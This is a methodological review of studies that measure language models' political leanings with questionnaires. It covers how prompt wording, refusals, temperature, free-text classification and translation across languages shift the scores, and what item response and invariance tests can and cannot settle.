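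| GPT-3.5 | asks how it "perceives" the statement | -1.5 | -1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | asks it to "state" its opinion | -3.2 | -4.4 |

Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but their positions moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. The word "perceives" produced the more left-wing of Mistral's two results and the more right-wing of GPT-3.5's. With that wording, the models are 4.5 points apart on the economic axis, whereas Mistral's "perspective" score and GPT-3.5's "state" score are only 0.4 apart.

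In the last experiment, the two models were told to take a clear stance on each statement in blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. For 19 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under most multiple-choice wordings but disagreed in most of its texts. Mistral did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

A general drop in agreement could explain much of what the team describes as a move towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. The published percentages correspond to 11 of 13 changed answers to social statements moving in the libertarian direction for GPT-3.5, and 9 of 13 for Mistral. Because 31 of the 43 social statements express an authoritarian view, about 9 of 13 would move that way if the models had stopped agreeing with randomly chosen statements. On the economic axis, 4 of 6 changes went to the right for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. A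 left-leaning model agrees mainly with left-wing statements, so a general drop in agreement would move its answers mostly to the right.

### Refusal as missing data

When a model declines to respond to some statements, the effect on its score depends on which ones it declines. If the refusals are unrelated to the answers it would have given, they make the score less precise but don't shift it left or right. If the model mainly declines statements on which it would have taken a left-wing position, its remaining answers make it look more right-wing than it is.

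Suppose a model that is forced to choose gives mild left-wing answers to 12 of the 18 economic statements of the Political Compass and mild right-wing answers to the other six. At about 0.35 points per mild answer, it scores -2.1. When free to decline, it skips eight of the 12 statements that it would have given left-wing answers to. If skipped statements add no points, it scores +0.7. Averaging the ten answered statements and scaling up to 18 increases the distortion, giving +1.3, and the ten answers alone don't reveal the problem.

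Forcing a choice fills in missing answers, but with ones the model would not otherwise have given. Röttger and colleagues object that such answers are weak evidence of the model's ordinary behaviour. Their objection matters most when the aim is to learn what users will read, and less when it is to find out whether a model that avoids taking sides still favours one when it has to choose.

Later models comply more readily, at least when pressed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues demanded a single digit and lost only nine of 3,720 answers. Debevc and colleagues' chat experiment produced almost no explicit refusals, but its Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models were playing an authoritarian left-winger, and that role makes taking sides part of the task. About 29% of the written explanations in that experiment contained qualifying language, though the word list used to detect it could not separate real hedging from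 ordinary caution. Neither result shows how often today's commercial models decline to answer when the prompt has no persona and does not insist on an option.

### Modelling refusal and stance separately

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Jasmin Wachter and colleagues measured refusal as well as agreement. They tested GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, along with a left-wing and a right-wing version of each that they had trained on small sets of sample answers. All six models responded freely to 105 statements about American politics. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted each response into one of the usual four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

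The first stage of the analysis concerns only whether a model answered. The probability that it declines item *i* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*αᵢ*(*θ* − *βᵢ*))).

This is the graded response formula with a slope *αᵢ* and a single threshold *βᵢ*, but *θ* is now the model's general tendency to decline. Refusal can therefore depend on both the model and the item.

The second stage uses only the remaining answers and estimates a separate trait, the left-right stance. It uses a generalised partial credit model, which compares neighbouring options. In its standard form, if the language model chose one of two neighbouring options, the probability that it chose the higher one follows the same formula. This stage has its own *θ*, its own slope for each item and a separate threshold for each step, so the steps between options need not be equal.

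| Model | Share of responses marked "prefer not to answer" |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% |
| GPT-3.5, trained left | 0.4% |
| GPT-3.5, trained right | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained left | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained right | 12.6% |

On the stance scale, both original models scored between their left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models avoid political positions more than they favour one side, and that earlier studies overstated the models' political lean.

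The refusal rates support the first half of that conclusion for these two models, but the second half is much less secure. GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements in an average run, so its stance score depends on those few items. The second stage also treats declined items as missing data that can be ignored, which is correct only if, among models with the same stance, declining an item is unrelated to how the model would have answered it. Finally, a score between those of two deliberately partisan versions can still be well to the left of the public.

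Each of the six models answered every item 105 times. The resulting 630 responses per item satisfy the team's rule of at least five responses per item in the questionnaire, but repeated runs do not add respondents. The sample therefore has at most six trait values, and the researchers created four of them by training. Items may separate these models well because the items resemble the training examples.

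The study does not test for DIF, although the researchers list detecting it, for example between model families, as an advantage of their approach. Comparing the two families would have meant comparing three models with three. The researchers call the work a pilot study, and its main contribution is separating refusal from stance, which later researchers could do with a larger sample. A better version would estimate both traits together and let them correlate.

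### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

To measure the effect of the prompt more systematically, Debevc and colleagues varied many of its features at once: the language, the introduction, the phrasing of the instruction, whether the question or the options came first, the labels on the options, their order, and the wording of any persona. With a persona, these features allow 134,400 combinations. The researchers drew 300 combinations for each model with each persona (or none) at each level of numerical precision. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which makes every setting of a feature appear about equally often. Each of the five phrasings of the instruction, for example, appeared about 60 times in every set of 300.

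The variance of a score then splits into two parts:

Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*]),

where *C* is the coordinate and *s* is the prompt. The first part is answer uncertainty, the variation that remains when the same prompt is repeated. The second is the variation between the average scores under different prompts. Suppose a model averages -4 under one prompt and -2 under another, used equally often, and the variance between runs is 1 under each. The variance between prompts is also 1, so the total is 2. More runs would reduce the uncertainty in each average but leave the two-point gap between them.

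Debevc and colleagues further divided the variation between prompts into the effects of the features they controlled and a residual. The residual includes the effects of combinations of features, such as an instruction that matters only in one language. The 300 draws are enough to estimate the separate effect of each feature, but not the effect of every combination.

Language had one of the largest effects on scores, often 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction phrasing, option labels and option order also moved most models' scores. Putting the options before the question had a consistently smaller effect than language. An introduction that identified the task as a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre. Almost all these effects were statistically significant in the seven larger models, but with 5,400 prompt configurations per model, even very small effects can be significant.

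One introduction, which told models to accept each statement's premise, had a much larger effect. In the chat experiment, it moved the social score by 0.6 to 3.1 points, depending on the model, and the economic score by at most 0.8 points. An instruction that raises agreement should move the social score more, because only the social axis has unbalanced keying.

The ten wordings in the 2024 study seem to have had a far greater effect than these features partly because the results were reported differently. That study reported the two most distant results, whereas Debevc and colleagues report something close to a standard deviation. The highest and lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution are about three standard deviations apart on average, so Mistral's economic gap of 2.4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.8.

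Large political differences are still detectable despite prompt effects of this size. Gemma 3 12B averaged -2.7 on the economic axis without a persona, -7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. The Marxist scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 across the sampled prompts. But rankings of commercial models often depend on gaps of about one point, which a change of prompt could plausibly reverse.

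### Why temperature 0 looks more stable than it is

At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), repeated runs agree almost perfectly. Debevc and colleagues found that total variation for their four largest models stayed roughly the same at every temperature, but at low temperatures less of it appeared between runs and more between prompts.

For example, under one wording of a single economic statement, a model gives "agree" a probability of 55% and "disagree" 45%. Under another wording, the probabilities are reversed. Changing the answer from "disagree" to "agree" changes the economic score by about 0.7 points.

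| | Variance between runs | Variance between wordings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.121 | 0.001 | 0.122 |
| Temperature 0 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

When a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, its answers at temperature 1 vary from run to run, and the wording hardly matters. At temperature 0, it repeats the same answer under each wording, but a minor change of wording can reverse that answer. Röttger and colleagues ran all their tests at temperature 0 and found contradictory answers across wordings on 14 statements for Mistral and 23 for GPT-3.5. Some of these contradictions may come from near ties and not from large changes in the models' answer probabilities. The published answers do not include those probabilities, so readers cannot tell which contradictions come from near ties.

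The effect of temperature also differs between model families. In the Debevc experiments, Gemma's results changed little with temperature. As the temperature fell, a much larger share of Qwen's variation came from differences between prompts, and a smaller share from differences between runs. Two models tested at temperature 0 can therefore look equally stable even if one is much less certain of its answers.

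### Writing first and choosing afterwards

Averaging over 300 prompts does not remove a shift that all multiple-choice prompts share. To check for such a shift, Debevc and colleagues compared direct multiple choice with their chat format, in which a model writes about the statement before it picks an option. The comparison covers only English, with 12 matched prompts per model.

| Comparison | Economic axis | Social axis |
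|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat minus multiple choice | -0.65 | -0.72 |
| Chat with explicit reasoning minus multiple choice | -1.91 | -1.54 |
| Qwen with reasoning minus Qwen without | -0.33 | -0.20 |

When the models wrote first, their scores moved to the left and in the libertarian direction. For ordinary chat, the uncertainty interval that allows for differences between models includes zero on both axes. The comparison with explicit reasoning covers only the Qwen models because Gemma 3 has no reasoning mode. The last row has many more matched runs and shows a much smaller effect. Even there, the two Qwen modes used different temperature and length settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

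Reasoning also made Qwen's scores more consistent across prompts, reducing the standard deviation on the social axis by a median of 44%. This difference in error variance would not by itself prevent a comparison of means. But the economic mean also moved, so the more consistent scores are estimates of a different position.

The two studies agree on the direction of the shift on the social axis but not on the economic one, where written answers made the 2024 models look more right-wing. Their prompts, models and ways of counting differ too much to show why they disagree. Until that is known, researchers have no general way to convert a multiple-choice score into a free-text score.

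### The error that a classifier adds

Researchers must convert free-text answers into numbers before comparing them with questionnaire scores, and the conversion adds error. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, a margin of 60 percentage points. If a classifier mislabels 5% of the agreements as disagreements and 5% of the disagreements as agreements, measured agreement falls to 77%, disagreement rises to 23%, and the margin shrinks to 54 points. Symmetrical errors like these pull every model's score towards the centre, much as lower loadings would. If the classifier mistakes disagreement for agreement more often than the reverse, it also shifts the average score, as a change in intercepts would. Errors that depend on a model's writing style can change how the models rank.

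GPT-4 classified the free texts in the 2024 study and matched human labels on at least 99% of a 200-text sample. The task was easy because the prompts had asked for a clear stance, and the human annotators disagreed on only five texts. Answers to less insistent prompts are harder to classify. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) collected 88,110 responses from 11 models, nearly all as free text. Two annotators who labelled a sample had a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

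An existing classifier performed poorly on these responses, so the researchers trained it further on 1,320 labelled examples. It reached an F1 score of 0.93 (1 means no errors) after they discarded every response it classified with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data. If most of the discarded responses were hedged, the results make the models look more decided than they were. Wachter and colleagues report no check of their classifier against human labels, even though they criticise other researchers for using unvalidated models as judges. Their scheme also has no category for answers that present both sides, so "prefer not to answer" may include both refusals and balanced answers.

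### Rewording and reversing the statements

The experiments so far changed the text around a statement. Faulborn and colleagues also changed the statements themselves. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and from the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase and a political opposite of each, and one of the researchers checked them all. They asked about each of the three wordings in ten ways, which gave 30 versions of each statement.

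For each side of politics, they subtracted the share of statements that a model disagreed with from the share that it agreed with. Their measure of bias is

(margin for right-wing statements − margin for left-wing statements) / 2,

which runs from -1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and 50% of right-wing ones, and disagrees with the rest, scores (0 − 0.6) / 2 = -0.3. If a stronger habit of agreeing raises the shares to 90% and 60%, the score is still -0.3. The opposites therefore protect the measure against the answer habits that distort the social axis of the Political Compass.

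Reversed items give less protection against other differences between items. For example, one statement favours a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and its opposite calls for a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people. Someone could find the first mildly appealing and still agree with the second, because almost everyone does. An item and its opposite can have quite different thresholds, and a researcher who treats them as exact opposites assumes that this difference does not matter.

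Faulborn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned left, but that the size of the lean often varied from prompt to prompt. They also found that the Political Compass exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. One-sided wording alone therefore does not explain the direction of the lean.

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) used a stricter filter. They tested six models that are now old, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-3.5, on 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries. They added paraphrased, negated and opposite versions of each statement, varied the instructions, used both orders of the answer labels, and sampled 30 responses to each prompt. They counted a statement as reliable for a model only if the model's stance stayed the same under all these changes.

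Larger models gave reliable answers to more statements. On those statements, they agreed more with left-wing parties overall and supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. They also supported law and order, usually a right-wing position, and showed no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. A single left-right score would not show these differences between topics.

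Ceron and colleagues' filter removes answers that depend on wording, but each model keeps its own set of reliable statements, so a ranking may compare scores that come from different items. If one model is reliable mainly on the environment and another mainly on policing, the first will look further left even if the two would agree on every statement. The filter also cannot detect a shift that affects all versions of a statement equally, because the answers stay consistent.

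### Phrasing and further training

Kamal and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions by more than chance would produce. They call their study a factor analysis, but their factors are experimental conditions, such as the prompt, not latent traits. Analysis of variance estimates no loadings and cannot show whether the statements measure one trait.

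The researchers tested four models with four to eight billion parameters on the ten wordings from the 2024 study. Wording significantly changed the economic score of all four but the social score of only one, Gemma 3. They then trained each model on eight datasets, four with political content and four without. Across all versions, they obtained 2,693 of the 2,880 planned tests. They discarded the others because some trained models left statements unanswered.

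Training usually changed the scores, whether or not its content was political. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's economic score by 4.3 points and its social score by 2.2. Training on political news summaries moved them by 2.4 and 0.9. Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their political answers after reading mathematical formulas, and take this as a reason to doubt the tests.

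Training may have changed something that deserves to be called the model's politics, or it may have changed how the model responds to questionnaire items, which would be DIF between the versions. A simple habit of agreeing can't explain a large shift on the balanced economic axis, but more arbitrary answers could, because they would pull a left-leaning model's score towards zero. The published coordinates can't separate these explanations, but results for individual statements could help.

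The most useful result for rankings is the interaction between wording and training, which tests whether a change of wording shifts the answers of the trained and untrained versions of a model equally. There was no clear evidence of a difference for Llama 3 and Falcon 3, but the shifts did differ for Gemma 3 and Mistral. In the earlier notation, a wording effect can therefore include a model-specific part *d* as well as a shared part *b*, even between versions of the same model.

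### A label on the scale

A few words can make a large difference when a model answers as a persona. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used data from 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. Models received each person's age, sex and numerical left-right self-placement, then chose between the same proposals.

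In one test, researchers added a short note about the persona, explaining that the lowest number meant extreme left and the highest extreme right. The answer options stayed the same, but the note changed 28% of Qwen3-32B's choices in Chile, 21% in France and 22% in Brazil.

The researchers also measured how strongly each proposal divided left from right, and correlated the model's results with people's. In Chile, with the proposals in their original order, adding the labels raised the correlation from -0.44 to 0.41. Without the labels, the model had divided the personas largely the wrong way round, as it would if it had read the scale backwards. The correlation also rose in France, from 0.49 to 0.83, and in Brazil, from 0.41 to 0.77.

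The labels raised agreement with the matched individuals' choices by only three to four percentage points on average. Even with the labels, swapping the two proposals changed 26% of choices in Chile and 43% in Brazil, and the simulated people still varied far less than the real ones.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia designed this test after seeing the original results. They ran it on only one model, so the figures may not apply to others. The test shows how a model uses a stated political position, but not how it would answer without a persona. The result is still a warning for studies that use personas as respondents, because a factor analysis of the unlabelled Chilean answers could have found a clear left-right dimension with left and right reversed.

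### Which level of invariance fails

| Level | Evidence of failure | What the data cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Labels reversed the relation between stated position and policy choices in Chile | Whether political items form the same factors in two formats |
| Metric | Higher temperatures bring a model's personas closer together | Whether format changes the loadings of some items more than others |
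| Scalar | Wording, premise instructions and written answers shift scores | How much of each shift all models share |

The evidence is strongest for the failure of scalar invariance, so a coordinate should come with a description of the prompt that produced it. The configural and metric findings come mostly from personas and may not apply to differences between models.

Only studies that give many models the same set of prompts can estimate how much of a shift in scores is common to all the models and so doesn't affect their rankings. Such studies should publish the answers to each statement, including refusals, because averages don't show whether a few answers changed or all of them did.

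Even then, the answers would not show which format gives the correct position. Röttger and colleagues prefer formats that resemble real use, and recommend limiting claims to a specific setting. Such formats make results more relevant to users, but this does not establish that an essay measures a general political trait better than a forced choice does.

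## The language of the questionnaire

If a model scores differently on a questionnaire in Spanish than in English, it may respond differently to the same content in Spanish, or the Spanish and English statements may have slightly different meanings. Studies of language effects handle this problem in different ways, which is one reason their results conflict.

### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, with four runs in each language. They compared each model only with itself, statement by statement, so a missing answer in one language removed that statement from the comparison. These are the average coordinates:

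| Model | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | -5.65 | -3.53 | -0.87 | -3.87 | -3.23 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | -5.68 | -5.75 | -6.62 | -5.28 | -6.74 | -7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | -5.71 | -5.81 | -7.43 | -6.09 | -6.67 | -6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | -6.28 | -6.28 | -5.96 | -6.03 | -6.44 | -6.65 |
| Mistral Large | -4.87 | -6.59 | -6.18 | -5.35 | -6.55 | -7.39 |

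The direction of the lean is fairly stable across languages. All 15 economic scores are on the left, and 14 of the 15 social scores are libertarian. Positions are much less stable. Switching from English to French moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 4.78 points on the economic axis, moved GPT-5.2 to the left by 1.72, and hardly moved Qwen-2.5 (+0.31). Switching from English to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 points on average, which is more than the average distance between two models in English (0.58).

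To see whether a shift on the economic axis depended on a few statements, the researchers drew 18 statements at random from the original 18, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated the shift, and repeated the process 10,000 times. For GPT-5.2 in French, the middle 95% of the results ran from -3.1 to -0.5, so the leftward shift is spread over many statements. GPT-4o's shift of -0.94 had a range from -3.7 to +2.1, so a different selection of statements could easily have reversed it. Of the 30 shifts between pairs of languages, 13 had a 90% range that excluded zero. The shifts that passed the stricter 95% test were also more than twice their standard deviation across runs.

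The paper's title refers to non-invariance, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran no latent-variable test of invariance, and five models would have been far too few for one. One of their results shows the risk of inferring structure from so small a sample. Across models and runs, the economic and social scores correlate at 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French, but GPT-3.5 accounts for most of this apparent merging of the two axes outside English. Among the average scores of the other four models, the correlation is about -0.8 in Spanish and close to zero in French.

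### Real reversals and near-ties

Mistral Large is the most right-leaning of the five models on economics in English and the most left-leaning in Spanish. The other four keep the same order in both languages, so the four pairs of models that reverse, out of ten, all include Mistral Large.

Chance variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. In English, Mistral Large is 0.78 points to the right of its nearest neighbour, and in Spanish it is 0.31 points to the left of its nearest neighbour. The published variances imply standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.13 for these gaps, although four runs give only a rough estimate.

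The social axis also has four reversed pairs between English and Spanish, but these are much weaker evidence. Every reversal is between two of the four models other than GPT-3.5, and in Spanish those four lie within 0.31 points of one another. Another four runs might well put them in a different order. Five social pairs reverse between English and French. In four of them, the models are at least 0.46 points apart in both languages, but in the fifth, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 apart in English. A count of reversed pairs doesn't show these differences, so researchers should also report the gaps and their errors.

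### Why one correction per language fails

Subtracting a constant from the French scores would make them comparable with the English scores only if every model shifted by the same amount. The average economic shift from English to French is +0.22. With that subtracted, GPT-3.5 would still be 4.6 points to the right of its English score, and GPT-5.2 would be 1.9 points to the left of its own, slightly further than before. No constant can bring both shifts closer to zero, because they have opposite signs. Subtracting a constant also leaves the order of the models unchanged, so it cannot undo a reversal. In the notation *t* + *b* + *d*, the model-specific part *d* is much larger here than the shared part *b*.

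A correction that also rescaled the scores, to allow for different loadings, would not work either. The three OpenAI models' economic scores are within 0.07 points of each other in English but spread over 6.6 points in French. A single formula for converting English scores into French ones would have to turn nearly identical scores into scores as much as 6.6 points apart.

GPT-3.5's score in French, (-0.87, +0.31), may not reflect a political position. It is close to the centre, where a model would score if its answers had little to do with the statements. The answers were not random, because random answers would have varied far more between runs. But a habit of agreeing with the statements could have moved the economic score towards zero and the social score in the authoritarian direction.

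*Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc, 2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and Gemini the official questionnaire in 14 languages. ChatGPT's only score outside the left-libertarian quadrant was (0.25, 2.26), in Persian. Agreeing with every statement would produce almost the same coordinates, about (0, +2.4), so a similar doubt applies to this result.

### Translation as a confound

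Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that five economic statements accounted for 57% of the total movement between English and the official Spanish version, counting movements in both directions. Some of those statements differed in substance between the two versions. Before looking at any answers, the researchers had also audited all 62 statements for changes in meaning and flagged ten. The flagged statements accounted for 17% of the movement on the economic axis and 22% on the social axis, not much more than their 16% share of the questionnaire. Removing them did not change the sign of any robust shift. Mistranslations that an auditor can spot therefore explain little of the result, but subtler differences could still contribute.

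The researchers then had the translation program DeepL produce new Spanish and French versions from the English original. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 statements differed from the official text. Twelve of the 13 robust shifts kept their sign and stayed robust. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from -1.72 to -1.19 and was no longer robust. With the new translation, GPT-4o is further left in Spanish than Mistral Large, which was the most left-leaning model with the official text. Mistral Large still changes places with the other three models.

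Across the five models, the shifts under the two translations correlated at 0.94 or higher. GPT-3.5 accounts for some of that agreement. Without it, the correlation for the economic shifts is about 0.79 for Spanish and 0.85 for French. Changing the translation moved the Spanish economic scores by 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.8 from changing the language. Part of the 0.5 may be chance, since the researchers collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions.

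Agreement between two translations does not fully remove the confound, because both come from the same English text. If an English political term has no close equivalent in Spanish, both translations will be inexact.

Rewording had larger effects. The researchers translated each version into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 statements in English, 57 in Spanish and 59 in French. GPT-3.5's economic shift in Spanish went from +2.13 to -0.03. Four of the five models had a robust leftward shift in Spanish after the rewording, whereas only Mistral Large had one with the official wording. This is partly because the reworded English questionnaire, the reference point for these shifts, placed four models between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right than the original.

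The French results were more stable. GPT-3.5 still moved 2.6 points to the right, and GPT-5.2 moved 3.1 points to the left. Yuksel and colleagues also found ChatGPT 3.5 further right in French than in English, by 1.9 points. In Spanish they found it 1.75 points further left, while the other study found it 2.13 points further right. They used the public website rather than the programming interface, and may have reached a different version of the model. Their ranking of the two chatbots was fairly consistent across languages. On economics, Gemini was to the left of ChatGPT in 11 of the 14 languages, tied with it in French, and to its right in Spanish and Polish.

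Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tried a different questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test. On this test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all moved left on economics in Spanish, and GPT-3.5's rightward shift disappeared. The shifts changed again when the researchers gave the models five Argentine political personas, such as a Peronist and a libertarian. Qwen-2.5 had no robust shift without a persona, but it had one between English and Spanish under two of the five.

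### High correlations between wordings

With all models pooled, the answers to the original and reworded statements correlated at 0.92 in English. This is compatible with coordinates that moved by one or two points. The correlation depends mainly on the large differences between statements, since a model firmly rejects some and firmly accepts others. The coordinate depends on a sum, which a few changed answers can shift considerably.

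Suppose a model uses the four options about equally often across the 62 statements. With the options numbered from 0 to 3, its answers have a variance of 1.25. After rewording, three economic answers cross from the left-wing side to the right-wing side by one step, between "disagree" and "agree". If the variance stays about the same, the correlation is

1 − (mean squared change) / (2 × variance) = 1 − (3/62) / 2.5 ≈ 0.98.

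At roughly 0.7 points per change, the economic score moves by about 2.1 points.

The correlation does not test equal loadings either, because loadings concern differences between respondents, whereas this correlation compares different items. For example, suppose an item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1 in one wording, and an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 in another. A model with a trait value of -2 gives the same answer in both:

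4 + 1 × (−2) = 2 and 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.

If this were true of every item, the model's answers to the two wordings would correlate perfectly, even though every loading had halved. The difference would show only in models with other trait values. For example, a model with a trait value of 0 would answer 4 and 3.

### Why studies disagree about language

Most multilingual studies with the Political Compass find clear language effects. Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) tested 15 models in 33 languages using machine translations, and also assigned the models nationalities. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, changing the language spread a model's scores about two and a half times as far from their centre as changing the nationality did. Nadeem and colleagues, in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), used the same benchmark on six other models, including GPT-5 and Claude, and also found systematic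 differences between languages. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) reports more variable results in five Pakistani languages than in English, although most models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

Gurgurov and colleagues used the questionnaire's official translations in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each. Language significantly affected scores on both axes for all seven models. Missing answers cannot fully explain this, because the Qwen models answered almost every item and their scores still differed between many pairs of languages.

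In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) found the opposite. They tested models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on the 239 voting advice statements from the earlier study by Ceron and colleagues. That study had used checks for consistency across wordings to select reliable statements. Weeber and colleagues used similar checks to select models, and kept the six of 15 that passed at least half of them. Language had no significant effect on the overall left-right stance of these models. There were a few differences on single issues, with answers in German, Spanish and Italian supporting environmental protection more than answers in English did.

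| Study | Questionnaire | Translation | Languages | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helwe and colleagues | Political Compass | machine | 33 | 15 |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Political Compass | official | 14 | 7 |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | Political Compass, IDRlabs | official and machine (Political Compass) | 3 | 5 |
| Weeber and colleagues | voting advice statements | original or translated, with a statistical control | 5 | 6 of 15, after screening |

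The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. Gurgurov and colleagues list every significant difference between two languages. Among the five large western European languages that Weeber and colleagues used, 26 of 140 comparisons (19%) are significant, compared with 35% of comparisons that involve at least one other language, such as Turkish, Slovenian or Persian.

The studies also compare language effects with different kinds of variation. Gurgurov and colleagues keep the statements fixed and test whether the difference between two languages exceeds the variation across the 11 wordings of the instructions. A small difference between languages can therefore be significant if the answers vary little across the wordings. This makes their finding that larger models have a greater number of significant differences between languages harder to interpret. The larger Aya model has 97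 such differences over both axes and the smaller one has 64, even though the larger model's languages lie much closer together on the compass.

Weeber and colleagues' tests do not pair each statement with its translation, so the large variation in answers between statements can hide a small difference between languages. Suppose a model's stances on the 32 environmental statements have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a scale from -1 to +1, and every stance is 0.1 further left in German than in English. If a researcher treats the two languages as separate samples, the difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.15 and is not significant, even though comparing each statement with its translation would show the difference in all 32 cases. The lack of significant results is therefore only modest evidence that the languages are equivalent.

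Screening probably reduced the language effects too, since a model that changes its answer when someone rewords a statement is likely to do so when someone translates it. But GPT-3.5 passed the screening, and it had by far the largest shift in the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. For GPT-3.5, the difference between the studies may come from the format. Weeber and colleagues averaged each stance over 72 versions of the statement, including negations and opposites, which partly cancels a tendency to agree more in one language than in another. The Political Compass does not cancel this tendency on its social axis.

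The language effect of 0.5 to 0.8 points that Debevc and colleagues found is close to a standard deviation across languages, so it will look smaller than a difference between two languages. If a model's scores are normally distributed across languages with a standard deviation of 0.7, two languages will differ by about 0.8 points on average. That matches the average shift from English to Spanish in the five-model study. The shifts from English to French were larger, averaging 1.8 points on the economic axis, or 1.1 without GPT-3.5.

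Studies disagree on whether English makes models look more or less left-wing. Gurgurov and colleagues found that English usually gave some of the most left-libertarian scores. Nadeem and colleagues found that models were slightly more conservative on economics in English than in the other European languages. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large were all further left in French than in English.

Weeber and colleagues also trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. The models' answers moved in the intended direction by similar amounts in all five languages. This is good evidence that political training in one language carries over to related ones. It doesn't show that the models started from the same position in each language, because a similar shift in every language would preserve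 any earlier differences.

### English and Chinese

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, comes closest to a latent-variable analysis of political answers in several languages. They gave four models 260 items from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and asked each question 300 times. Most items had similar distributions of answers across languages, but a minority differed strongly. Overall, the answers clustered by language more than by model.

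They then used the graded response model to place the models' answers and those of about 6,800 people from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China on the same scale of ideology. Differences between languages were again larger than differences between models, and the people's positions were clearly separate from the models'.

This scaling does not test invariance, because it gives each item the same slope and thresholds in every language and for both people and models. If an item is easier to agree with in Chinese for reasons unrelated to ideology, the difference can only show up in the trait estimates. The model-language combinations would then appear further apart than they are. A test would let the slopes and thresholds differ between languages and check whether the fit improved.

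The items also differ between languages. Some sensitive questions were never put to people in mainland China, so Han and Liu left them out of the simplified Chinese version. Item response models can place respondents who answered different items on one scale only if the shared items work the same way for everyone, and that assumption is in doubt. The 260 items also cover subjects such as happiness and social trust, so the main dimension in the answers may not be ideology.

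Missing answers were a larger problem in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times each. After up to five attempts per item, 17% of the English answers and 9% of the Chinese ones were still unusable. For Kimi K2, the figures were 34% and 6%. The study averaged the remaining answers, so a model's English and Chinese scores could come from different items.

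None of the seven questionnaires is political, but two measure traits closely related to politics. One covers moral foundations, such as loyalty and fairness, and the other covers social dominance orientation. In Chinese, models tended to score higher on loyalty, authority, purity and dominance, and lower on fairness. The size of these shifts varied by model, and some models' scores rose on one scale and fell on another. Shao and colleagues conclude that language changes the shape of a model's profile rather than shifting every score by the same amount.

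Much of each model's profile survived translation. A classifier trained on English answers was up to 78% accurate at identifying which of the nine models had produced a set of Chinese answers. Training on Chinese answers and testing on English ones gave up to 73% accuracy, and guessing would give 11%. Scalar invariance can still fail badly in such cases, because a pattern of answers can stay recognisable while the averages shift.

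### A DIF test that exists for ability questions

This kind of test is missing for political questionnaires, but researchers have run it on questions with right answers. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models on translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in seven languages.

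They started with the simplest item response model, which is the graded response formula with a slope of 1 and a single threshold. The trait is the language model's ability, and the threshold is the item's difficulty. They estimated the difficulties separately in each language. Models may do worse in Swahili than in English on every question, so a rise in difficulty is not DIF by itself. To allow for this, the researchers took the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages and used them as anchors. The DIF of any other item is then

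(difficulty in Swahili − difficulty in English) − (average of the same difference over the anchors).

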